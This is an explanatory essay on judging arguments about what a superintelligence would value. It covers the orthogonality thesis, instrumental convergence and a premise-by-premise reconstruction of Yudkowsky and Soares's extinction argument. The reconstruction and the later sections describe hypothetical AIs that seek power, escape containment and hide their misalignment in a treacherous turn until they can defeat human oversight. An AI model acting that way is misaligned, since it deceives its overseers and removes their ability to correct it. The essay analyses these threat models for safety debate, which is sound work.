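# How to evaluate arguments about what a future superintelligence would value

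## What is being predicted, and what a prediction could rest on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive work. As of October 2026, nobody has built one. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI company executives still argue about what one would want, and they reach incompatible conclusions: that it would be indifferent to people, that it would be more moral than people, that it would seek power, or that it would leave humanity in peace. Anyone who regulates or builds AI has to decide how much weight these arguments deserve. Evaluating them mostly takes ordinary careful reasoning, but nobody can examine a superintelligence, so a mistaken argument can go uncorrected for a long time.

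### The basic terms

According to Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), a superintelligence would dwarf our cognitive abilities the way ours dwarf a mouse's. Superhuman skill in a single field is not enough. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 (Arbital, *Deep Blue*), but it could only play chess.

In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) could still describe every existing AI as unable to achieve goals outside a rather narrow domain. That description is now out of date, because the strongest systems of 2026 are far broader. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) take general-purpose systems for granted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Their main test case is a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write the product code for robots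 working alongside people, and they expect companies to face such decisions more and more often. An AI that a company would consider for this work is very capable, but still well short of one that greatly outperforms humans at nearly everything.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with their other goals. His examples of final goals are deliberately strange, such as an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people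 want to stay alive for its own sake, whereas the sand-counting AI would have a reason to keep running only because it can't count sand while switched off.

Here, an agent's "values" are its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. Showing that an AI would want electricity doesn't establish what it values, because it might want electricity only as a means to something else.

Asking what a superintelligence would value assumes that it has goals. Everitt and colleagues report a dissenting view from the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that a growing collection of AI tools, each doing part of the work of AI research, could become superhumanly capable without containing an agent that pursues goals. Others reply that developers would have strong incentives to turn such tools into agents, or that the collection might come to behave like an agent. The question is unsettled, so anyone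 arguing about a superintelligence's values should state which kind of system they assume.

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its makers or humanity would want. Suppose a manufacturer builds an AI to run a paperclip factory, and the AI ends up with making paperclips as its final goal. The manufacturer wanted an income and a livable world. These goals can conflict even if the AI has no ill will toward anyone.

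Everitt and colleagues say that if two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. This follows almost directly from their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Whether the goals would conflict is a separate question.

### Deep uncertainty

Some uncertainty is tame. A gambler at a roulette wheel does not know where the ball will land, but does know how the wheel works, what the odds are and what each result pays. Questions about the distant future are seldom like this. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy for the research institute RAND, use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

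- the right model of how the main forces at work relate to each other;
- the probabilities to put on the uncertain quantities in the model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Their example is sustainable development over the twenty-first century. The values of a superintelligence are at least as hard a case, and all three difficulties apply. People disagree about the model, because a single agent with a fixed goal and Drexler's collection of tools would lead to quite different predictions. Nobody can estimate the probabilities from earlier superintelligences, since there have been none. And two people might agree that an AI would keep everyone safe and comfortable while making all the important decisions itself, yet disagree about whether that was a good result.

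RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a more recent summary, keeps the words "cannot agree" and extends the disagreement to stakeholders as well as experts. A forecaster who is sure of one model can therefore still face deep uncertainty if other informed people are equally sure of a different one. A single figure for the chance that a superintelligence would be hostile may still be useful, but it is fair to ask which model it came from and how much it would change under a rival model.

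Claims about a future superintelligence can still rest on evidence, but of a different kind. Barrett and colleagues hold that an argument must connect to fact at every level of uncertainty. When uncertainty is low, a direct measurement of the system can provide that connection. When uncertainty is extreme, people have only structural and theoretical arguments, and these must connect to fact too. The researchers tested their method at that extreme by applying it to the case Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rejecting such an argument because it contains no measurements of a superintelligence would be unreasonable, but a reader can reasonably ask where its theory connects to anything that someone could check.

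### Predicting a stronger player

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else" (Vinge's account is quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*). Vinge came to think the problem was general, because an author cannot work out the plans of a character who plans better than the author does.

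We may be able to predict something about a superintelligence even if we can't predict its individual actions, as chess illustrates. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So when IBM's programmers built a machine that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to predict its moves in their own heads. With enough paper and a very long life, they could have worked through the program by hand, which is why Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition "without machine aid". But they knew all along that the machine would try to win.

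*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) asks what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". The weak player cannot tell their styles apart. To predict either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of how the game will end, in which he puts more probability on final positions where Kasparov has won.

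Arbital describes a thought experiment that separates the two kinds of belief. A chess player writes down, for every position, the probability of each move that Deep Blue might make. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. In any given position the player has the same expectations about both programs' next move, yet he expects Deep Blue to beat him and RandomBlue to lose. If RandomBlue makes a move he thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, but if Deep Blue does, he should conclude that it has found something he missed and that his position is worse than he believed.

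Yudkowsky's other example shows what the forecast of a win rests on. A friend is driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, provided that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the streets. The last two conditions concern ability. The first is a goal, and the forecast fails without it, because an equally skilled driver who secretly wanted him to miss the flight would make sure he missed it. One reader of the essay objected that none of this is strange, because a thermostat set to 20°C also lets us predict a room's temperature without predicting when the heating will switch on. The objection is fair, and it supports the same conclusion, because that prediction depends on knowing the thermostat's setting.

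Suppose Kasparov plays a child, and a spectator doesn't know whether he wants to win or to let the child win. The spectator can be confident that Kasparov, being so good, will get the result he wants, but can't infer from his skill which result that is. Similarly, the more capable an AI is, the more confident we can be that it will get what it wants, but we can predict very little about the outcome without knowing its goal. Someone who argues that a superintelligence's intelligence would surely lead it to treat us kindly, or surely lead it to sweep us aside, has left out a premise connecting intelligence to goals. There may be a good defence of such a premise, but the premise has to be stated before anyone can assess it.

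There are other reasons why predicting a chess game is easier than predicting a superintelligence. Kasparov had a long record of beating strong players, and nobody has such a record for a superintelligence. Chess also limits what a player can do. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it will not upset the board. An AI acting in the wider world might have options that no forecaster has thought of.

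### Five grounds for a prediction

If a superintelligence's capability does not determine its goals, something else must. Bostrom names three possible ways to predict what would motivate a superintelligence, and he returned to them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

**Design.** If the designers can engineer an AI to stably pursue a goal they have chosen, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. The forecaster then needs to know who will build the AI and what they will want from it. This is a strong basis for prediction if the makers have a definite goal in mind, they succeed in giving it to the AI, and it survives later changes to the system. Most arguments from design are weaker than they sound because they don't establish all three conditions. "Companies will want a safe product, so the AI will be safe" and "an army will want a weapon, so the AI will be a killer" both cover only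 what the makers want. Bostrom notes that even if an AI could have a particular goal, instilling it may not be easy.

**Inheritance from a human template.** Bostrom is referring to whole brain emulation, a high-fidelity software copy of a particular human brain. Such a copy might keep the original's motives, and might keep some of them even after enhancement to superintelligence. He cautions that the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them. A language model doesn't fit this case, because it learns from text that people wrote and isn't a copy of anyone's brain. It may still absorb human values from that text, but supporting that claim requires evidence about training.

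**Convergent instrumental reasons.** Some intermediate goals would be useful to agents with very different final goals (a claim called instrumental convergence), so a forecaster might predict them without knowing the final goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. An engineer could recognise an efficient way of moving electrical power without knowing what the power was for. *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, an essay on civilisations that approach the physical limits of technology, similarly conjectures that their technology might converge strongly while remaining compatible with a wide range of values. Greater intelligence makes this kind of prediction easier, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to see which means serve its ends. But because these predictions are about means, they can support a conclusion about how an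 AI would behave without revealing its final goals.

Arguments about superintelligence draw on two further grounds as well.

**Counting possible goals.** Bostrom asks readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form one small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but in that space they are close neighbours. Some people go on to argue that because most possible goals are nothing like ours, an AI's goals will probably be nothing like ours either. This is called a counting argument. Bostrom's picture by itself shows only that an AI *need not* care about what we care about. To conclude that it probably will not, one needs a further premise about how developers and their training methods select a mind from that space.

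Someone arguing by **analogy** takes a lesson from a familiar case, such as human evolution, our treatment of animals or the behaviour of present AI systems, and applies it to superintelligence. This works only if the cause at work in the familiar case is also at work in the new one. Bostrom points out that it would not be very surprising if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury and its offspring, since evolution would have shaped it as it shaped us. That reason does not apply to an AI that did not evolve. He also borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had given a human desire to a creature with no human ancestry. The same mistake can also be reassuring, as when people expect a superintelligence to be gentle because the wisest people they know are gentle.

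Real arguments usually mix these grounds. Someone might say that developers will try to make an AI kind, that they will fail because so few possible goals are kind ones, and that whatever goal it does have will give it a reason to take our resources. The sentence takes a few seconds to say and rests on design, counting and instrumental convergence in turn. Evidence for one part of it does nothing for the others, so an evaluation has to take it apart before judging it. The stages are:

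1. Write the argument out as separate premises.
2. Check any premise about what every rational agent would want.
3. Check any premise that counts possible goals.
4. Check any premise drawn from evolution or from today's AI systems, including claims about what training can instil.
5. Ask what could show the prediction wrong.
6. Combine the premises and find the weakest.
7. Allow for errors that nobody has spotted, then decide what to do.

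## Write the argument out as separate premises

Authors who want to persuade the public seldom number their premises. They tell stories and draw comparisons, so a reader can finish a book convinced without knowing which statements the conclusion depends on. Once someone writes the premises out, a critic has to say which one is false, and a defender knows which one needs support.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suits this exercise because its conclusion is blunt and several people have already tried to break its argument into parts. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, and Soares is its president.

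### Fix the claim first

Starting with the conclusion helps because it determines what the premises have to prove. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

The thesis is about a superintelligence, so the good behaviour of today's chatbots doesn't directly contradict it. That behaviour may still be evidence against one of the premises.

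The thesis also specifies how people would build the system. In current training, engineers set up billions of numbers and let an optimisation process adjust them. Nobody can tell by reading the adjusted numbers what behaviour they encode. A researcher with a fundamentally different method could accept the thesis and still hope to build a safe superintelligence.

Values appear in the premises rather than the thesis, and the premises assume surprisingly little about them. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* requires only that the AI be a competent optimiser for some goal other than its developers' goals. Evidence that a superintelligence would feel no hatred therefore does not refute the argument.

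Last comes the strength of the claim. "Possible", "likely" and "almost certain" require different support, and different things defeat them.

| Strength | What the premises must show | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Nothing rules the outcome out | A reason why it cannot happen |
| Likely | The outcome is more probable than not, given how people actually build AI | Alternatives that are together at least as probable |
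| Almost certain | All the alternatives together are very improbable | One alternative with a probability of, say, 10% |

"Will die" belongs in the bottom row. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once gave the journalist Kevin Roose a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Other statements of the case use softer words. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) calls losing control the "default outcome". A critic should ask whether that means "almost certain" or only "what to expect if nothing changes".

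Numbers need the same care. In MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate statement of the case, the institute's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. That is a different quantity from the one in the book's title. If extinction in this scenario can come only from a superintelligence, then

P(extinction) = P(someone builds it) × P(extinction, if someone builds it).

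The first factor cannot exceed 1, so the second must be at least as large as the product. Someone who gives extinction a 90% probability overall, and thinks there is some chance that nobody builds a superintelligence, must give the book's conditional claim a probability above 90%.

### Yudkowsky and Soares in four premises

Barrett and colleagues reconstructed the book's argument as four premises, all of which have to hold. They offer it as a sketch and as one interpretation. Their conclusion, a "civilisational catastrophe", is weaker than the book's because some people might survive it.

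| Premise | Sub-claims |
|---|---|
| **A. Reachable.** Current techniques can produce superintelligence. | A1. Capability grows with computing power and data. A2. No barrier stops the current approach before it gets there. |
| **B. Unaligned.** The resulting systems do not have goals compatible with human survival. | B1. Nobody can specify or inspect the goals that training produces. B2. Instrumental convergence drives the systems to seek power. B3. Nothing protects human survival by default, so indifference is enough to kill us. |
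| **C. Overpowers.** A misaligned superintelligence defeats human oversight. | C1. It gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. C2. It escapes containment. |
| **D. Irreversible.** The first lethal failure is final. | D1. Nobody can learn from extinction and try again. D2. The AI conceals its misalignment until humans have already lost control, so they get no usable warning. |

Listing the premises separately makes it easier to see that the title is a conditional that doesn't depend on premise A. Even if current techniques can never produce a superintelligence, it could still be true that one produced that way would kill everyone. A reader who rejects A has a good reason to worry less, but has not refuted the title. Premise A matters for the policy the authors want, an international treaty to stop the work.

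Premise B contains three different kinds of claim. B1 concerns training, B2 concerns what capable agents in general have reason to do, and B3 concerns what happens to people when a powerful agent ignores them. B1 alone doesn't show that an AI's goals would be harmful, because goals that nobody can inspect might be harmless. To get from B1 to conflict, the argument needs a reason to expect harmful goals, and for that it relies heavily on a comparison with human evolution.

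Barrett and colleagues then asked which of the argument's simplifying assumptions are "true enough" to use. Engineers rely on such assumptions all the time, as when they treat a surface as frictionless. The researchers considered four:

- *Capability grows with computing power and data.* They accepted this for the past, but doubted whether the trend will hold all the way to superintelligence.
- *Nobody can list or inspect all the goals of an AI trained by current techniques.* They accepted this, and added that high confidence about future systems would take more theoretical work.
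- *AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success, seek power.* They accepted this as a model, citing theory and experiments.
- *A powerful misaligned AI hides its misalignment until it is confident of winning.* They accepted this too. It describes what writers on AI call a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while weak and pursues conflicting goals once it is strong.

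The third verdict looks generous. The stated explanation is that training rewards completing goals, so an AI learns to seek power as a means to complete them. But an AI might learn to complete its tasks without learning to seek more power than those tasks normally involve.

They were more doubtful about the argument as a whole. They suspected that it would be hard to dismiss every significant objection completely, and therefore hard to show that the remaining doubt was small enough for a decision this serious. They also found two further premises that the authors need for their treaty but defend far less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. Someone who accepts A to D could still reject the treaty by rejecting either of these premises.

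Other people divide the case differently. Kraus organises his doubts around how hard it is to align an AI with human interests, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen in the years before anyone builds one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses six premises for a related argument. No division is uniquely correct, but a good one separates claims that need different evidence. By that test, premise B would be better split into three.

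### A word that changes its meaning

An argument can look valid because the same word appears in two premises, when the word means something different in each. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make this charge about "intelligence". They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk, meaning a risk to the survival of humanity, as follows:

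1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The second premise is a short form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading. But they argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, the kind humans have and more of it, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal.

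Müller and Cannon then try to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them on ethical grounds, and a system far beyond us in every cognitive respect should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. AlphaZero plays board games at a superhuman level and threatens nobody, because it only evaluates moves within the game. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. They ask why a system able to step that far outside the game would not also ask whether winning at Go matters.

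The mathematician Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would need some standard for comparing them. If an AI that wants to maximise paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. By that standard, it will usually do better to keep the goal it has.

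Häggström also finds an ambiguity in Müller and Cannon's complaint that some thoughts seem to be "accessible" to the imagined Go program while ethical ones are not. He answers that the program could certainly consider the thought that killing everyone is bad, but might not conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then "killing everyone is bad, other things being equal" is also false.

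Häggström acknowledges that this reply works only if no other meaning of "bad" would change what the program does. His defence fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. He also admits that part of his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable goals like paperclip-making are possible.

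Häggström has the stronger case in the narrow dispute about meaning. This can be tested by replacing the word with its definition wherever it occurs. "An AI extremely good at achieving goals in a wide range of environments is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control" and "any degree of skill at achieving goals can go with any goals" are still reasonable as the first and second premises. But Müller and Cannon did find a gap, because the argument also needs the premise that a superintelligence which reflected on its goals would not adopt moral ones as a result. Their three-line version leaves this premise out, and Häggström had to spend most of his paper defending it.

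The substitution test also works on reassuring arguments. Suppose someone argues that a superintelligence would be wiser than any human, that wise people are kind, and that a superintelligence would therefore be kind. In the first premise, "wiser" means something like "better at judging what is true and what will work". In the second, "wise" describes people we admire partly because they care about others. If we replace each word with its definition, the conclusion no longer follows.

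Some definitions are suspicious without being ambiguous. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. They do describe intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world, so a superintelligence steers towards outcomes by definition. That is fine if they use the same definition when they argue that companies will build one. Showing that companies will build superb predictors would not be enough, because the definition also requires steering.

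### A weak claim in the evidence, a strong one in the conclusion

A premise can also keep its wording while the argument relies on increasingly strong readings of it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, identifies this problem with the term "goal-directed". She sets out the usual case for AI x-risk in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed; if so, their goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe; and if most of these systems have such goals, the future will probably be very bad.

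One reason given for the first step is that systems that pursue objectives are economically valuable. But a system can be goal-directed in the weak sense that it tends to bring about some outcome in a range of circumstances. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot that runs on a huge number of rules of the form "if X, then do Y". It reliably tidies the house but never looks for strange new ways to make it tidier. The second step needs a stronger kind of goal-directedness, close to that of a utility maximiser, which ranks all outcomes by a single measure and always takes the action it expects to score best. For many such measures, the agent would have a reason to want control of practically everything.

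Her thermostat example shows how much lies in between. A simple thermostat switches the heating on and off. A cleverer one might also open and close the windows. A system much further along the same spectrum keeps your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, influencing your culture and building a mining empire. All of these systems are in some sense trying to keep the room warm, but only the last is frightening.

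Grace also doubts that the market favours strong maximisers. If they tend to cause harm whenever their objective is slightly wrong, users have a reason to prefer something milder, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She does think that coherence arguments, which hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, point towards strong maximisers. How strong this pressure is, and how quickly it acts, is an empirical question.

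The same shift in meaning is possible in Yudkowsky and Soares's case. As Kraus reports, they say that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, in the sense that it defends its pieces and exploits its opponent's mistakes. They argue that training for success instils this kind of wanting. Later they predict a mind that seeks "the best, most efficient way to fulfill strange alien purposes". Stockfish pursues victory relentlessly on the board, but it has never tried to acquire a faster computer. Yudkowsky and Soares need to give a reason why the wanting would spread beyond the task.

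MIRI's *The Problem* holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. This is a serious reply to anyone who expects useful superintelligence without goals, and it has become stronger since Grace wrote, because companies are now deliberately building agents that work on their own. It gives less reason to think that such an agent would pursue its goals without limit. Grace says the gaps she lists may be fillable, so the right response to a gap is to look for what would fill it.

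Optimists make the same mistake when they see that an AI is considerate in ordinary conversations and conclude that it cares about people. Those conversations are evidence that the AI tends to act considerately in familiar situations, but the conclusion is about situations unlike any it has met, including ones in which it no longer needs our approval.

### From "possible" to "probable"

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from one reading of it to another. On the modest reading, very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible. On the ambitious reading, a high intelligence is almost equally likely to have any set of motivations. The ambitious reading does not follow from the modest one. A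 bookshop can stock any book in print, but the owner chooses the stock, so nobody would predict what is on the shelves by drawing titles at random.

Müller and Cannon's three-line argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Häggström reads this as meaning that the probability of disaster is above zero. On that reading, the argument can hold up even if there is considerable doubt about its premises. His own estimate for the next hundred years is roughly 10%, and he refers readers to a book for his reasons. That number can't be derived from the short argument alone. Anyone who cites the argument to show that disaster is "likely" or "almost certain" has to add further premises.

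Critics can overreach in the same way. Kraus says it is hard to rule out that near-future AI systems will be capable enough to help with alignment research and well-behaved enough not to kill anyone. If there is a substantial chance of this, and such help would often succeed, a claim of 99.5% is too high. That doesn't show that things will probably go well, and Kraus doesn't claim it does. He thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

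### When a premise is missing

Before calling a premise missing, a critic should check whether it appears elsewhere in the authors' work. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Introduction* that their book covers "the entire core argument", and they answer further questions in online supplements to each chapter. When the essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* objected that they mostly fail to address the differences between evolution and AI training, a commenter asked whether those arguments were in the supplements. Conversely, *Resources for Chapter 6* does not explain how an AI confined to a computer could threaten anyone, because the printed chapter does.

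If the premise is absent, the critic has to supply the weakest version that makes the argument work and say that they added it. A stronger version is easier to attack, but the argument may not depend on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, distinguish AIs weak enough to study safely from the first AI powerful enough to defeat humanity, and they expect safety methods that worked on the weaker AIs to fail on the powerful one. Kraus finds no clear reason for such a sharp division. He suggests they may be assuming a sudden jump in machine intelligence past some threshold, like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees, and he replies that such a jump is far from certain.

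This is a fair attempt to strengthen the argument, but a weaker premise might be enough. Even if capability rises smoothly, there will be a first system that could win a conflict with humanity, and the argument depends on whether tests on the slightly weaker system before it predict how this one will behave. With smooth progress they often would, which is the strength of Kraus's objection. They would not if the systems conceal their misalignment until they can win (sub-claim D2). So the argument needs either a sudden jump or successful concealment, and someone who has refuted only the jump still has to address concealment.

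Defenders of an argument are usually the best judges of whether a reconstruction is fair. After publishing their paper, one of its two authors posted the reconstruction on LessWrong, a forum where many people take AI risk seriously, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, and asked readers to point out anything the pair had missed. The paper tries to repair the argument with extra assumptions, including that no goal is better than any other, so that people who disagree about human extinction could not even discuss which of them is right. Häggström, who defends the argument, calls this "a pretty bad straw man" because he is sceptical about objective morality and still discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily.

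## Check premises about what any rational agent would want

Häggström's dispute with Müller and Cannon depended on whether an agent that reasons well enough would end up with moral goals. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a different claim about capable agents in general, that nearly all of them would have reason to seek power. Such claims are attractive because, if being rational were enough to give an agent a particular goal, forecasters could predict that goal without knowing who builds the AI or how. So a critic has to find out how much follows from rationality alone.

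### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

If the orthogonality thesis is true, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so an AI's extreme intelligence does not by itself show that it must care about people or that it could never devote itself to paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of a paperclip-maximising AI that is about to turn your atoms into paperclips but lets you argue first. If it had made a mathematical error, you could save yourself by pointing it out. Otherwise, it is hard to see what would persuade it, except showing that sparing you would eventually lead to more paperclips.

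The thesis is only about what is possible, so it gives no probabilities. It would be true whether every AI company succeeded in building a kind superintelligence or every one failed. It should worry only people who were counting on intelligence to guarantee kindness.

The orthogonality thesis has exceptions, even as a claim about possibility. Bostrom himself mentions a superintelligence whose final goal is to be stupid. Miller and his co-authors add a more practical exception, which depends on the AI's surroundings. If an AI promises Alice a reward for treating it well, then once she has done so, keeping the promise would only leave the AI worse off, so a selfish AI would break it. Alice foresees this and treats the AI badly. The AI would serve its original goal better if it could visibly rewrite that goal to make breaking promises painful to it. A smart enough AI might therefore give up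 part of its original goal in order to be trusted.

This could reassure people who hope that an AI would have to become trustworthy, but Miller and colleagues say it holds only if the AI cares how other agents treat it and those agents can see its goals, at least in part. If nobody can see its goals, faking the change is easier than making it. And if one AI quickly becomes far more powerful than everyone else, it has nobody to bargain with, and the orthogonality thesis applies in full.

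*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks the thesis more directly. It calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they treat intelligence and values as entirely separate, whereas an organism's values shape its intelligence, since what it learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect an AI's knowledge and goals to develop together, but not yet a reason to expect the goals to be good, because a system that learned whatever helped it make paperclips would also have an intelligence shaped by its values. Ruling out such a system requires the further premise that only certain values can support the growth of a powerful intelligence.

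### Would it discover moral truth and act on it?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths the way it would discover theorems. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that a future AI that was a genuine moral agent would align with objective moral values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

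The same paper points out that moral laws differ from physical laws because we can break them. So an AI could know the moral law and still break it. The argument works only if knowing what is right would make the AI do it, which is the third condition Häggström listed. This requirement is easy to miss because the phrase "genuine moral agent" is ambiguous. If it means an agent that can understand moral reasons, a superintelligence would probably be one, but it might not act on those reasons. Good behaviour follows immediately if the phrase means an agent that does act on them, but then we need an argument that a superintelligence would be such an agent.

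Anyone who finds moral realism comforting is also assuming that the true morality would treat us gently. An AI that followed objective morality "whether or not its designers wanted it to" might do things that people would hate.

Petersen has a more careful argument that doesn't require moral realism. He builds it mostly from claims that Bostrom already accepts:

1. People can't program a complex final goal in advance, because it has too many details. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because the AI has used up all the paper.
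2. The AI must therefore learn its final goal.
3. Learning requires a standard of correctness, and any such standard looks like a further final goal. Petersen's way out is to use coherence as the standard. The AI adjusts its beliefs and goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as untouchable.
4. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Looking backwards, there is none between the AI and the people who designed it, so their intentions bear on what its goal is.
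5. Nor is there a sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's. An AI that tries to make all these goals cohere is doing something very like ethics.

The third step fits how people seem to change. When Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, we don't think he has switched goals at random or merely found a better way to get what he always wanted. For the fourth step, Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. This makes her seem more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

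The weak point is the step from learning other people's goals to adopting them. A historian can work out what a medieval king meant a law to achieve without wanting to achieve it. Similarly, an AI could understand that its designers wanted useful paperclips and go on making useless ones, unless it already wanted to do what they meant. Petersen discusses a related objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. Petersen hopes that a superintelligence's beliefs about the blurred lines between persons would keep it from having such a goal. But a Caligula who accepted that those lines are blurred could simply want suffering for everyone, himself included.

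Petersen also concedes that his argument may not cover simple goals. If engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, and the goal of maximising such clips were enough to start a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. The other 70% includes cases where people make an AI ethical on purpose, so it is not the chance of a disaster.

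Both sides therefore need a premise about motivation. This kind of optimism depends on the premise that reasoning well would lead a superintelligence to give weight to people's interests, whatever it wanted at first. The opposing view depends on the premise that a superintelligence could examine its goals thoroughly and still give those interests no weight. To predict harm, its proponents also need evidence that developers will produce such an AI, which the orthogonality thesis can't provide.

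### From useful to catastrophic

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed the idea of instrumental convergence in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its best-known formulation in 2012. Miller and colleagues compare it to predicting what a stranger wants. We may know nothing about his ambitions, but we can guess that he wants health and money, since both help with almost anything. The usual list of things that would help an AI in the same way includes survival, resources, information, greater intelligence and keeping its current goals.

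The last item depends on Häggström's point that an agent will judge any new goal by the one it already has. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to its ends, because once it abandons the goal, it no longer has that end. This may show that dropping a goal isn't irrational, but it does less to change the forecast that agents will keep their goals. An agent planning for many paperclips next year has a reason today to make sure it will still want them then.

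Bostrom's formulation infers what an agent is likely to do from what would help it. Thorstad (2026) separates these two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and adds a third, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs.

| Claim | What it says | The same claim about people and money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. | Money would help most people get what they want. |
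| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. | Most people would try to get money. |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. | Most people would take over the world for money if they could. |

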